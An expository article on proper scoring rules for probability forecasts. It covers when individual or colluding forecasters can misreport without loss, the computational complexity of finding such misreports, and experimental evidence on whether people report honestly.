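# Safe Misreporting under Proper Scoring Rules and the Complexity of Finding It

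## What is a proper scoring rule, and when is a misreport safe?

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster based on the probabilities she reported and the outcome that occurred. The rule is proper if no report gives her a higher expected score than reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower one. Meteorologists use such rules to grade weather forecasts, and economists use them to find out what people believe. Forecasting websites also use them to score their users. Good Judgment Open uses the quadratic, or Brier, score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

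Properness concerns only the average payment of one forecaster acting alone. A forecaster might instead want never to earn less than honesty would have paid her, and several forecasters might coordinate their reports and share the money. Whether they can misreport without risk depends on the payment scheme and on what counts as a risk. Even if a safe misreport exists, they still have to find it. The arithmetic is trivial for a single yes/no event, but for many logically linked events it can require more computation than any computer can perform.

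### The quadratic rule

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system". He observed that a forecaster often finds it easier to work out how a forecast will affect her score than to work out the weather, so she may not state what she expects. His remedy was a score that takes the stated probability of each possible class of weather, subtracts 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it did not, squares the differences and adds them up. The average over all occasions ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that were certain and wrong every time. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and ten forecasts of the chance of rain scored 0.19. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

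McCarthy stated the general idea of properness in 1956. Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the word in a 1968 paper, according to Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005).

Brier's score is a penalty, so low is good, and most recent statistical work keeps that direction. Researchers who study payments to forecasters usually turn it round. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, pay a forecaster who reports probability q of rain 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if it rains and 1 − q² dollars if it stays dry. Writing x = 1 for rain and x = 0 for no rain puts both cases into one formula:

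s(q, x) = 1 − (q − x)²

A report of 0.6 earns $0.84 if it rains and $0.64 if it does not. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) puts a 2 in front of the squared error, because Brier's sum counts the error on "rain" and the equal error on "no rain" separately. The 2 does not change which report is best, because multiplying all payments by a positive constant, or adding a fixed amount to them, never does.

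Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability of rain is p. Her expected payment from reporting q is

E(q) = p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²)

Differentiating with respect to q gives 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(p − q). The slope is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it, so the expected payment has a single peak at q = p. Expanding the same expression shows what a misreport costs:

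E(q) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

The first two terms do not depend on the report. The last term, the squared distance between report and belief, is the expected loss from misreporting. A forecaster whose report is ten percentage points away from her belief earns one cent less on average.

The linear rule, which seems simpler, pays the forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. In an example from Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a forecaster believes the chances are 70% sunny, 20% cloudy and 10% rainy. If she reports this belief, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she expects 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. For a yes/no event, Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the best report under the linear rule is 0 if the belief is below one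 half and 1 if it is above.

Their paper also contains a quick test for smooth rules, which divides the slope of the no-rain payment with respect to the report by the slope of the rain payment. If the rule is proper, this ratio must be −q/(1 − q) at report q, since otherwise a forecaster who believes q could gain by changing her report slightly. The quadratic rule passes, but the linear rule fails because its ratio is −1 for every report, which is correct only at q = 1/2.

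### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

The quadratic rule is one of a very large family of proper scoring rules, and the same graph describes them all. For any fixed report q, the expected payment plotted against the belief p is a straight line from the no-rain payment at p = 0 to the rain payment at p = 1. Let G(p) be the expected payment of an honest forecaster who believes p. If the rule is proper, no other report has a higher expected payment, so G(p) is the height of the highest line at p. G is therefore convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, and the line for each report q touches G at q.

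The construction also works in reverse. Take any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, draw the tangent at q, and pay the forecaster the height of that tangent at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it does not:

s(q, x) = G(q) + G′(q)(x − q)

Here G′(q) is the slope of G at q or, where G has a kink, any slope that keeps the line below the curve. The resulting rule is proper, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight segments. Mathematicians call this the Savage representation, after Leonard Savage.

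For the quadratic payment, G(q) = 1 − q + q². At q = 0.6 the curve has height 0.76 and slope 0.2. The tangent at that point reaches 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84 at the right-hand edge and 0.76 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.64 at the left-hand edge, which are the two payments from before. If a forecaster who believes 0.4 reports 0.6, her expected payment is the height of this tangent at 0.4, which is 0.72. If she reports honestly, it is the height of the curve at 0.4, which is 0.76. The gap of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 difference between her report and her belief, which matches the earlier result from calculus. Honesty is the unique best report because a tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact.

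The logarithmic rule pays ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Its curve is G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which becomes vertical at both ends, so a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens receives minus infinity. The two rules therefore treat overconfidence very differently. For a forecaster who believes 0.6, a report of 0.9 costs 0.09 in expectation under the quadratic rule and a report of 0.99 costs 0.15. Under the logarithmic rule the corresponding losses are 0.31 and 1.18. (The units differ, so only the growth from one report to the next is worth comparing.)

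Some rules are proper without being strictly proper. One that Freeman and colleagues discuss pays a dollar if the report favoured the outcome that occurred, with reports of 0.5 and above counted as favouring rain. Its G is the larger of q and 1 − q, which forms two straight pieces that meet in a kink at one half. A forecaster who believes 0.6 can report 0.9 and receive the same payment as for reporting 0.6, whether or not it rains. The honest report is still a best report, but so is every other report on the same side of one half.

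### Several forecasters at once

A principal, the person who wants the forecast, often asks more than one forecaster and may let each payment depend on the others' reports. Chun and Shachter (2011) call any such scheme a contract function. It takes all the forecasters' reports and the outcome, and returns a payment for each forecaster. Paying each forecaster separately by the quadratic rule is one contract function. Another, for two forecasters, pays each her own quadratic score minus the other's, so one forecaster's gain is always the other's loss.

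A contract function is proper if each forecaster maximises her expected payment by reporting her belief, whatever the others report. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected payment. One can test whether a contract function is proper by holding the others' reports fixed. Each forecaster's payment must then be a proper scoring rule in her own report. The two-person scheme meets this condition because a forecaster's report does not affect her rival's score.

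### What "safe" can mean

In the most demanding sense, a misreport is safe in every outcome if it pays at least as much as the honest report would have, whatever happens. The forecaster's beliefs matter here only because they determine the honest report. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 but reports 0.7 receives $0.91 instead of $0.84 if it rains and $0.51 instead of $0.64 if it does not, so this misreport is not safe. Under the rule that pays a dollar for favouring the right side, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 is safe in every outcome but gains nothing.

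Freeman and colleagues use "misreport safely" in a different sense, which concerns the reports of other forecasters. A misreport is safe against every report of others if, whatever the others report, its expected payment under the forecaster's own belief is at least that of honesty. They give the example of a scheme that pays everyone a constant amount, where an agent can report anything and will not regret it once the other reports become public. They call a contract function weakly dominant proper if it is proper and every misreport has a strictly lower expected payment than honesty for at least some reports of the others.

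A misreport that is safe in this second sense can still do worse than honesty, depending on the weather, because the forecaster averages over outcomes. Under the linear rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 expects a payment of 0.52 from reporting honestly and 0.60 from reporting 1. The payment doesn't depend on anyone else's report, so the exaggeration is safe whatever others report. It is not safe in every outcome, because on a dry day the exaggerator gets nothing and an honest forecaster gets 0.40.

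*It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) gives a parallel definition for mechanisms in general, such as auctions and ways of dividing goods. A manipulation is safe if it never leaves the agent worse off than telling the truth, whatever the others report, and profitable if it leaves her better off for some of their reports. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, bidding slightly less than the item is worth to her is both safe and profitable. Bidding its full value gains her nothing even if she wins, so the lower bid can't leave her worse off, and it leaves her better off whenever it wins. A manipulation is profitable in this sense if it helps under even one combination of reports, however unlikely, so it need not benefit the agent on average.

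The phrase "safe strategic vote" comes from voting theory and concerns a different risk. When a voter casts an insincere ballot, like-minded voters may follow her example, and she does not know how many will. Hartman and colleagues point out the danger that too many or too few people carry out the same manipulation. Her vote is safe if, for some number of followers, it gives a better result than a sincere ballot would, and it never gives a worse one. This setting involves no forecasts and no payments that depend on an uncertain event.

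Voting theorists use "scoring rule" for something else, which can easily cause confusion when searching the literature. Their scoring rules give candidates points according to their rank on each ballot. For instance, the Borda rule with three candidates gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. A theorem that manipulating Borda elections is hard does not carry over to the Brier score. The fuller name, "positional scoring rule", avoids the ambiguity.

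A misreport that is profitable only in expectation differs from a safe one. Given the possible outcomes and her guesses about other people, the forecaster gains on average but accepts that she may lose. Many real incentives to misreport are of this type.

The other is riskless profit, a positive net payment in every outcome. This guarantees that a forecaster does better than by staying out of the scheme, but honesty may pay more. Suppose that each of three forecasters receives her quadratic score minus the average score of the other two, and that the other two report 0.4 and 0.8. Their average score is 0.80 if it rains and 0.60 if it does not. A forecaster who reports 0.6 nets 0.04 in either case. If she believes 0.9, honesty would net 0.19 in rain and −0.41 in dry weather, for an expected payment of 0.13 by her own belief. By taking the certain profit, she gives up 0.09 in expectation and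 ends up 0.15 worse off if it rains. The literature uses the word "arbitrage" for both ideas. As Neyman and Roughgarden note, Chen and colleagues apply it to an individual's riskless profit in a wagering scheme. Chun and Shachter apply it to coalitions whose joint misreports raise their total payment above what honest reports would have brought, whatever the outcome.

### How hard it is to find one

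A single yes/no question has two outcomes, so checking that a misreport is safe in every outcome takes two subtractions. Thirty yes/no questions have about a billion combinations of answers, and each further question doubles that number. Computer scientists classify such problems by how the work grows with the size of the input.

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can this misreport ever score lower than an honest report?" is typically in NP, because a single combination of answers where it scores lower proves a "yes". coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has such a proof. "Is this misreport safe in every outcome?" is in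 coNP, because the same combination proves a "no". Everything in P is also in NP and in coNP. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems of counting how many short proofs exist, rather than just deciding whether one does. Counting can be hard even when finding a single example is easy. Counting the combinations in which a misreport loses is a #P problem, and computing an expected payment over exponentially many combinations often amounts to a weighted count of the same kind.

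Even when the best answer is hard to find, a good approximation may not be hard to find. For any fixed margin of error, such as 1%, a polynomial-time approximation scheme finds, in polynomial time, a solution within that margin of the best one. The running time may grow very quickly as the margin shrinks.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Voting researchers have long treated hardness as a possible defence against manipulation, and Hartman and colleagues list the complexity of finding a profitable manipulation among the established measures of how manipulable a mechanism is. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It implies that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance correctly unless P equals NP. An algorithm may still solve most instances quickly, including those that come up in practice, and a manipulator needs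 to solve only the one she faces.

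## Can a lone forecaster misreport safely?

A lone forecaster cannot misreport safely under a strictly proper scoring rule. If she reports anything other than her belief, at least one outcome she considers possible will give her a lower score than an honest report would have. The proof is short and works for any number of outcomes.

A lone forecaster cannot misreport safely under a strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose she believes p, which gives outcome x probability p(x), and some other report q pays at least as much as p whatever happens, so that s(q, x) ≥ s(p, x) for every x. Multiplying each inequality by p(x) and adding them up shows that her expected payment from q is at least her expected payment from honesty. This contradicts strict properness, under which q has a lower expected payment. Choosing a misreport at random doesn't help either, because every misreport has a lower expected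 payment than honesty, and so does any average of them.

For a yes/no event, a forecaster who misreports expects to lose because she is in effect placing a series of bets on the event, each slightly unfavourable at her own odds. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 and reports 0.61 gains about 0.8 cents if it rains and loses about 1.2 cents if it stays dry. At her odds of 60 to 40, this is almost exactly a fair bet. Each further step is a bet on worse terms. Going from 0.70 to 0.71, for example, gains 0.6 cents if it rains and loses 1.4 cents if it stays dry.

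### Rules that are proper but not strictly proper

If the rule is merely proper, the same averaging argument gives a weaker conclusion. A misreport that never pays less than honesty must have the same expected payment as honesty. Since the payment differences are never negative and their probability-weighted sum is zero, the misreport must pay the same as honesty in every outcome the forecaster thinks possible. It can pay more only in outcomes she considers impossible.

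When pay is constant, every report is safe. Under the rule that pays one dollar for favouring the right side of one half, only misreports on the same side as the belief are safe. Two reports earn the same pay in both outcomes when they share a tangent to the graph of the convex function G, which happens along a straight piece of the graph. Finding the safe misreports therefore only requires finding the straight pieces.

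Forecasters who are certain are an odd exception. If the one-dollar rule is changed so that a report of exactly 1 costs five dollars when it doesn't rain, the rule is still proper, because someone who is sure of rain gives that penalty no weight. But she could safely report 0.99 instead. She would collect the same dollar if it rains and save five dollars if it doesn't, though she is certain it will.

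A misreport that is harmless to the forecaster still hurts the person paying for the forecast. Under the one-dollar rule, that person cannot tell whether a report of 0.9 came from a forecaster who believes 0.6. Freeman and colleagues point out that forecasters on constant pay have no reason to gather information if doing so takes any effort or money.

### From payments to behaviour

The impossibility proof compares payments, so concluding that a forecaster will report honestly requires further assumptions. Her beliefs must be coherent, meaning that her probabilities for linked events fit together, since otherwise there is no single set of weights for the averaging step. She must care only about her expected payment, which rules out risk aversion and any other stake in the outcome or in how people use her forecast. She must also be unable to influence whether the event happens. Finally, the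 scheme must score every report, or at least leave her no way to profit from the ones that go unscored, and this assumption fails when checking is limited.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.8 and is paid by the quadratic rule. An honest report pays her $0.96 if it rains and $0.36 if it does not, or $0.84 on average. If she reports 0.5, she gets $0.75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious person might prefer that certainty. But this misreport is not safe relative to honesty, because it pays her 21 cents less if it rains. Risk aversion can give her a reason to misreport, but it cannot make a misreport safe in every outcome, because the proof does not depend on her attitude to risk.

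Most risk-averse forecasters would stop short of 0.5. Economists usually describe them with a utility function u, which rises more slowly as payments grow, and assume that they maximise expected utility. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use exponential utility, u(z) = −e^(−θz), where z is the payment and θ measures risk aversion. Setting the slope of expected utility to zero under the quadratic rule gives the best report q:

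q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × e^(−θ(2q − 1))

The last factor pulls the report towards one half. With p = 0.8 and θ = 1, the solution is about 0.72. θ = 1 is a lot of risk aversion for payments of up to a dollar, since a person with θ = 1 would pay 43 cents to avoid a coin flip to win or lose a dollar. But the effect depends only on the product of θ and the size of the payments, so someone with θ = 0.01 would move her report just as far if the payments went up to $100.

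If the principal knows the utility function, there is a repair, which Liu and Saona credit to Fang and colleagues (2010). Start with a rule h that is proper for a forecaster who cares only about expected payments, and pay her u⁻¹(h(q, x)), the amount of money whose utility to her is h(q, x). Her expected utility is then the expected value of h, and honesty maximises it. For θ = 1, one such scheme pays

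ln 2 − ln(1 + (q − x)²)

dollars, which always lies between $0 and $0.69. The forecaster who believes 0.8 now gets $0.65 or $0.20 from honesty, which is worth as much to her as a certain $0.54. Reporting 0.5 would bring a certain $0.47.

Liu and Saona prove that a rule s is proper for such a forecaster exactly when the transformed payments e^(−θs) are the tangents of a positive concave function. The Savage representation uses a convex function instead. The function here is concave because she wants the transformed payment to be small.

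The weak point is θ, which principals rarely know. Liu and Saona also ask which rules are proper for every θ at once, and very few are. Apart from reports of complete certainty, such a rule must either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a lower fixed amount if it doesn't. With only two possible payments, cautious and bold forecasters alike simply want the best chance of the larger one. So a principal who insists on a rule that works for all of them ends up with the one-dollar rule or something close to it, and with all its harmless misreports. (The same kind of rule reappears as a defence against collusion.)

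A forecaster can also misreport safely under some rules designed to make her do research. Liu and Saona look for the rule, with payments between 0 and 1, that makes a forecaster willing to bear the highest research cost. For a yes/no event, they find an optimal rule under which all reports below the initial probability earn the same payment for a given outcome, as do all reports above it. The rule rewards her for learning whether the event is more or less likely than initially thought, but she can misstate how much more or less without changing her payment.

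The principal can avoid the two-payment restriction by using a lottery with a single prize, where the report determines the chance of winning. A forecaster who wants the best chance of the prize should then treat that chance as a risk-neutral forecaster would treat money. According to Liu and Saona, Lambert showed in 2011 that such lotteries can elicit exact probabilities even when the principal knows little about attitudes to risk. Hossain and Okui introduced one version, the binarized scoring rule, in 2013, and experimental economists have widely adopted it.

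### Do people report honestly when they see the incentives?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on questions where they knew the right answer. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for example eight in ten, and then asked them to state that chance. A report of q gave a student a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. Each student did this in ten rounds and made two more guesses per round after seeing balls drawn from the urn.

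All the students read that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning, but some were told more than others about what their chances were. In one group of 60, the screen showed the two winning chances for any report a student was considering. These students misstated the probability they had just been given in 41.5% of cases. The rate was 21.7% in another group of 60, who saw no figures for their chances of winning. Half of the second group reported the given probability in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of the first.

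The gap came from probabilities other than one half. For those, the error rates were 52.8% with the numbers and 20.3% without them, while at exactly one half the two rates were almost equal. With the numbers on screen, 53.7% of the false reports on these probabilities lay between the given value and one half, and 32.6% lay between the given value and the nearer extreme. Another group started without numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

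Ordinary risk aversion does not easily explain this misreporting. The prize was always $8, so a risk-averse student had no reason to hedge, and the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues suggest that many students looked at the two chances of winning separately. At a given probability of 0.8, moving the report down to 0.7 cuts the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The gain is larger than the loss, but red is four times as likely, so the move lowers the overall chance of winning. One student explained that a report of 50% wins three times out of four whichever urn comes up, but an honest report of 80% would have won 84% of the time.

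A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced the error rate for off-centre probabilities to 39.8%, still about twice the rate among students who saw no numbers. So bad arithmetic explains only part of the effect.

The mistakes also cost little. The average false report was off by about 17 percentage points, and an error of that size lowers the chance of winning by less than three percentage points, or about 22 cents in expected winnings. Larger stakes might make people more careful, and a professional forecaster has more practice than a student in a one-hour session. Still, under the quadratic formula, losses near the honest report are always small compared with the payments.

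The effect also appears without lotteries. When Danz and colleagues ran an online version with the ordinary quadratic rule, 39.2% of reports on off-centre probabilities were false when participants were given the numbers, and 25.6% when they were not. Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers. These misreports were neither safe nor profitable, so they do not contradict the theorem. But they suggest that people may choose a report that feels safe, such as one half, even when it lowers their chance of winning and gives them no protection.

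### When nobody checks some of the reports

Danz and colleagues paid each student for only two of the thirty guesses. Paying for a sample of forecasts gives people no new reason to misreport, provided that the selection doesn't depend on what they report and the remaining forecasts earn a fixed amount or nothing. Each expected payment then shrinks by the same factor, so the best report doesn't change.

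Problems arise when the reward for an unchecked report depends on what it claims. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) describes a home exam in which students grade themselves and want high grades. The teacher can call some of them in for a supervised retake. A student of competence t scores t on average in the retake, so if the exam is pass or fail, her competence is her probability of passing.

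Suppose the teacher applies a proper rule to the students she calls in, giving a student who claimed r and then scored s a grade of 2sr − r², and lets everyone else keep the grade they claimed. If she calls in a fraction v of the class at random, a student's expected grade is

(1 − v)r + v(2tr − r²)

and its peak is at r = t + (1 − v)/(2v). With 80% of the class in the retake, students who have room to exaggerate add 12.5 percentage points to their true competence. With half the class, they add 50. The exaggeration is a gamble, because a student who gets caught does worse than an honest one. If the teacher calls in nobody, it becomes both safe in every outcome and profitable.

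Meir and colleagues show that the teacher has to check everyone, even if she can check high claims more often than low ones. A student who knows nothing and claims a small r gains r if unchecked and expects to lose only r² if checked, so the teacher must check such a claim with probability at least 1/(1 + r), which approaches 1 as r shrinks. The checks also can't become rarer for higher claims, because at any claim that might go unchecked, a slight exaggeration would benefit the student unless it raised the chance of being checked.

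Meir and colleagues state the same result for schemes that add a fixed bonus to every unchecked grade, but that version is too strong. With a bonus of 1, suppose the probability v(r) of checking a claim r starts at v(0) = 0 and rises at the rate (1 − v)/(1 + r − r²). The slope of the student's expected grade is then 2(t − r)(v + rv′), where v′ is the derivative of v. The slope is positive when r is below t and negative when r is above t, so honesty is optimal even though no claim is certain to be checked. (An inequality in the printed proof is reversed at the step that would rule this out.) The scheme is useless for grading, however, because a student who knows nothing gets full marks.

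In their own, more practical repair, the teacher checks a claim of r with probability r. A student who isn't checked receives r + 1/4, and one who is checked takes the retake and receives 2s − 3/4, whatever she claimed. Her expected grade is 1/4 + 2tr − r², which peaks at r = t. The combined rule is therefore strictly proper, although the unchecked grade alone would reward exaggeration and the retake grade alone would ignore the claim. If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher checks half the class. An honest student's expected grade is (t − 1/2)² higher than she deserves, so nobody's expected grade is more than a quarter too high. More elaborate versions can bring both the amount of checking and this excess close to zero, but only if the teacher may give very large negative grades.

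### Finding the best report under an arbitrary rule

Under a strictly proper rule, the forecaster has nothing to compute, because the best report is their true belief. An improper rule requires computation, but the problem is still easy if the principal writes the rule out as a table, with a row for each possible report and a column for each outcome. The forecaster calculates the expected payment for every row and picks the highest, or compares each row with the honest one to see which misreports are safe. The work is proportional to the size of the table.

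Some improper scoring rules have safe, profitable misreports that are easy to find. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, describe a test of yes/no questions in which a student may leave blanks. She gets full marks if she answers at least a set number of questions and makes no mistakes, and zero otherwise. Suppose she needs five answers and knows three. If she honestly leaves the rest blank, she gets zero. If she guesses two more, she gets full marks with probability 1/4 and otherwise still gets zero.

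A test with n yes/no questions has 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, so for a long test the principal would have to state the scoring rule as a formula rather than a table. Hartline and colleagues remark that computing the best response to an arbitrary scoring rule "may be NP-hard". They don't prove it, but an artificial example does. Suppose a rule pays a dollar if the reported answers satisfy a given list of logical conditions and nothing otherwise, whatever the truth is. Finding answers that earn the dollar is then the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. If the forecaster's honest answers violate a condition, any set of answers that meets all the conditions is a safe and profitable misreport. She could quickly check whether a given set meets them, but she may be unable to find one that does. No sensible principal would pay for forecasts this way, and the example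 doesn't show how hard the problem is for more natural rules.

Hartline and colleagues also give a general way to turn an improper rule into a proper one. The principal asks the forecaster for her belief, finds the report with the highest expected payment under the old rule given that belief, and pays her as if she had submitted it. If she lies about her belief, the principal will choose a report that is no better for her in expectation, so honesty is optimal. On the test with blanks, the student would admit that she knows only three answers and the principal would guess for her. Instead of guessing, the principal could also give her a quarter of full marks for certain.

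The conversion moves the computation from the forecaster to the principal without making it any easier. If the principal can find only a fairly good report for each belief, the new rule may not be proper, because stating a false belief might lead the search to a better report. Hartline and colleagues suggest having the forecaster state her belief and separately choose the best report she can find under the old rule. Her stated belief then doesn't affect her payment, so she gains nothing by lying about it, but she also has no financial reason to state it carefully. Alternatively, the principal can fix a short list of reports in advance and always choose the best one on the list for the stated belief. The search is then exact and honesty is optimal again, though a forecaster with an unusual belief may be paid less than the old rule would have allowed.

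## How can forecasters gain in every outcome by reporting an average?

Under a strictly proper rule, a single forecaster cannot earn more in every outcome by misreporting, but a group usually can. Suppose three forecasters believe the chance of rain is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the principal pays each of them separately by the quadratic rule. If they report honestly, they earn a total of $1.84 if it rains and $2.44 if it stays dry. If all three report 0.4, the average of their beliefs, they earn $1.92 if it rains and $2.52 if it stays dry, which is 8 cents more in either case.

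Freeman and colleagues, who give this example, credit the observation to a 1985 survey by French, *Group Consensus Probability Distributions*. It follows from a familiar identity about squares. Under the quadratic rule, each forecaster loses the squared distance between her report and the outcome x. If n forecasters believe p₁, …, pₙ and the average of these beliefs is m, then

Σ(pᵢ − x)² = n(m − x)² + Σ(pᵢ − m)²

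The left-hand side is the total loss from honest reports, and the first term on the right is the total loss if everyone reports m. The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree and does not depend on the weather. They avoid this part of the loss by reporting m, which in the example saves them 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08. The gain grows with the square of the gaps between their beliefs, so two forecasters who believe 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as two who believe 0.4 and 0.6.

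### Sharing the money

The common report alone doesn't make each member better off. If it rains, the forecaster who believes 0.2 earns 28 cents more than she would have by reporting honestly, but the one who believes 0.6 earns 20 cents less. The members therefore have to agree in advance how to share the money. They could, for example, give each member what her honest report would have earned plus a third of the 8 cents. The forecaster who believes 0.2 then hands over about 25 cents if it rains, mostly to the one who believes 0.6. If it stays dry, the forecaster who believes 0.6 hands over about 17 cents, mostly to the one who believes 0.2.

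These transfers amount to a bet on the weather between the two forecasters. Each expects to lose 4 cents by reporting 0.4 instead of what she believes, but to win nearly 7 cents from the transfers. Both can expect to win the bet because they disagree about the odds. The collusion is therefore consistent with the result that a lone forecaster always expects to lose by misreporting.

### The recipe for any smooth rule

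French's argument covers concave rules, under which the payment for each outcome, plotted against the report, bends downwards. Reporting the average therefore earns more than the average of the payments for the separate reports. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2011) extended the result to every strictly proper rule for a yes/no event, provided the payments change continuously with the report. Whenever the members of a coalition disagree, there is a common report they can all submit that earns them more in total than honest reports would, whatever the outcome.

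Chun and Shachter define a scheme as admitting arbitrage for a coalition if the coalition can gain in every outcome whenever its members disagree. Freeman and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a scheme admits arbitrage if, for even one set of honest reports, some coalition can jointly misreport so that its total payment falls in no outcome and rises in at least one.

To find the common report, the members use the convex function G from the Savage representation, which gives an honest forecaster's expected payment. They average the slopes of G at their beliefs and all report the q where G has that average slope:

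G′(q) = [G′(p₁) + … + G′(pₙ)] / n

Because the slope of G rises continuously, exactly one q satisfies this equation, and it lies between the lowest and the highest belief. To see why it works, recall that a report q earns G(q) + G′(q)(x − q). Subtracting the total of the honest payments from n times this amount, and writing x − pᵢ as (x − q) + (q − pᵢ), gives the coalition's gain:

Σ[G(q) − G(pᵢ) − G′(pᵢ)(q − pᵢ)] + (x − q)[nG′(q) − ΣG′(pᵢ)]

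The choice of q makes the second square bracket zero. The outcome x appears nowhere else, so the gain is the same whether or not it rains. Each remaining term is the height of the curve at q above the tangent at pᵢ, which is positive unless pᵢ equals q. Mathematicians call this height a Bregman divergence. It is also how much someone who believed q would expect to lose by reporting pᵢ.

For the quadratic rule, G′(q) = 2q − 1, so averaging the slopes is the same as averaging the beliefs. Each term in the sum is (q − pᵢ)², and the total for beliefs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 is again 0.08.

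The graph also shows the gain. Averaging the tangents to G at the members' beliefs gives a straight line that lies below the curve. If we slide this line upwards, it first touches the curve at q, and the distance it has moved is the gain per member, about 2.7 cents in the example.

No other joint misreport guarantees the coalition more, even if members report different numbers. A person who believed q would expect each member to earn the most by reporting q, so she would expect any other set of reports to earn less in total. Those reports must therefore pay less in at least one outcome. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove this for events with any number of outcomes, provided that the averaged slopes match those at some report.

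### Other rules and more outcomes

For the logarithmic rule, G′(q) = ln[q/(1 − q)], which is the log-odds of q, so the coalition averages its members' log-odds. If their beliefs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, they all report about 0.386, which raises their total score by 0.185 whether or not it rains. Reporting the plain average of 0.4 also raises the total in both outcomes, because the logarithm is concave, but the gain is 0.288 if it rains and 0.118 if it does not.

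Averaging log-odds also averages how much evidence the forecasters have for rain, because under Bayes' rule each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to a forecaster's log-odds. The resulting probability can be far from the plain average when some beliefs are extreme. For beliefs of 0.01 and 0.5, it is about 0.09, while the plain average is 0.255.

The plain average can fail under rules that are not concave. Under the spherical rule, a forecaster's score is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. Chun and Shachter consider two forecasters who assign an event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. If both report 0.25, their combined score is about 0.033 lower than with honest reports if the event happens. If both report 0.275, it is about 0.044 higher in either outcome.

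The scoring rule's continuity also matters. Let G(q) = |q − 1/2| + (q − 1/2)², which has a kink at one half, and let a report of exactly one half score zero in either outcome. The rule is strictly proper, but forecasters who believe 0.5 and 0.6 have no joint misreport that beats honesty in every outcome. The kink doesn't remove every opportunity for arbitrage, though, because forecasters who believe 0.4 and 0.6 can beat honesty in every outcome by reporting 0.45 and 0.55.

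With more than two outcomes, G has slopes in several directions and the coalition averages all of them. Neyman and Roughgarden show that a report with these average slopes always exists for the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules, but not for every strictly proper rule. If no such report exists and the payments are continuous and bounded, the members can report the q that minimises the sum of the Bregman divergences. They still gain in every outcome, though not necessarily by the same amount.

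The calculation is easy for a single question. The members compute n slopes, average them and find the report with that slope. The quadratic and logarithmic rules have simple formulas for this last step. For other smooth rules, the members can repeatedly halve the interval between the lowest and highest beliefs, and about ten halvings locate q to within a thousandth. The work grows in proportion to the number of forecasters, so computational complexity does not protect the principal.

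### How much freedom a coalition has

A coalition can earn more than it would by reporting honestly, whatever the outcome, even if its members don't report their exact average. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden's paper on arbitrage-free contract functions, three forecasters believe 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If all three report 0.6, together they earn 14 cents more in either outcome under the quadratic rule used here. (Neyman and Roughgarden double the penalty, so their figure is 28 cents.) Any common report from 0.546 to 0.637 also brings a gain in both outcomes. A report of 0.546 gains only 0.2 cents if it rains and about 33 cents if it stays dry, so the coalition can arrange to gain much more in dry weather without risking a loss relative to honest reporting. The members can also gain by choosing different reports.

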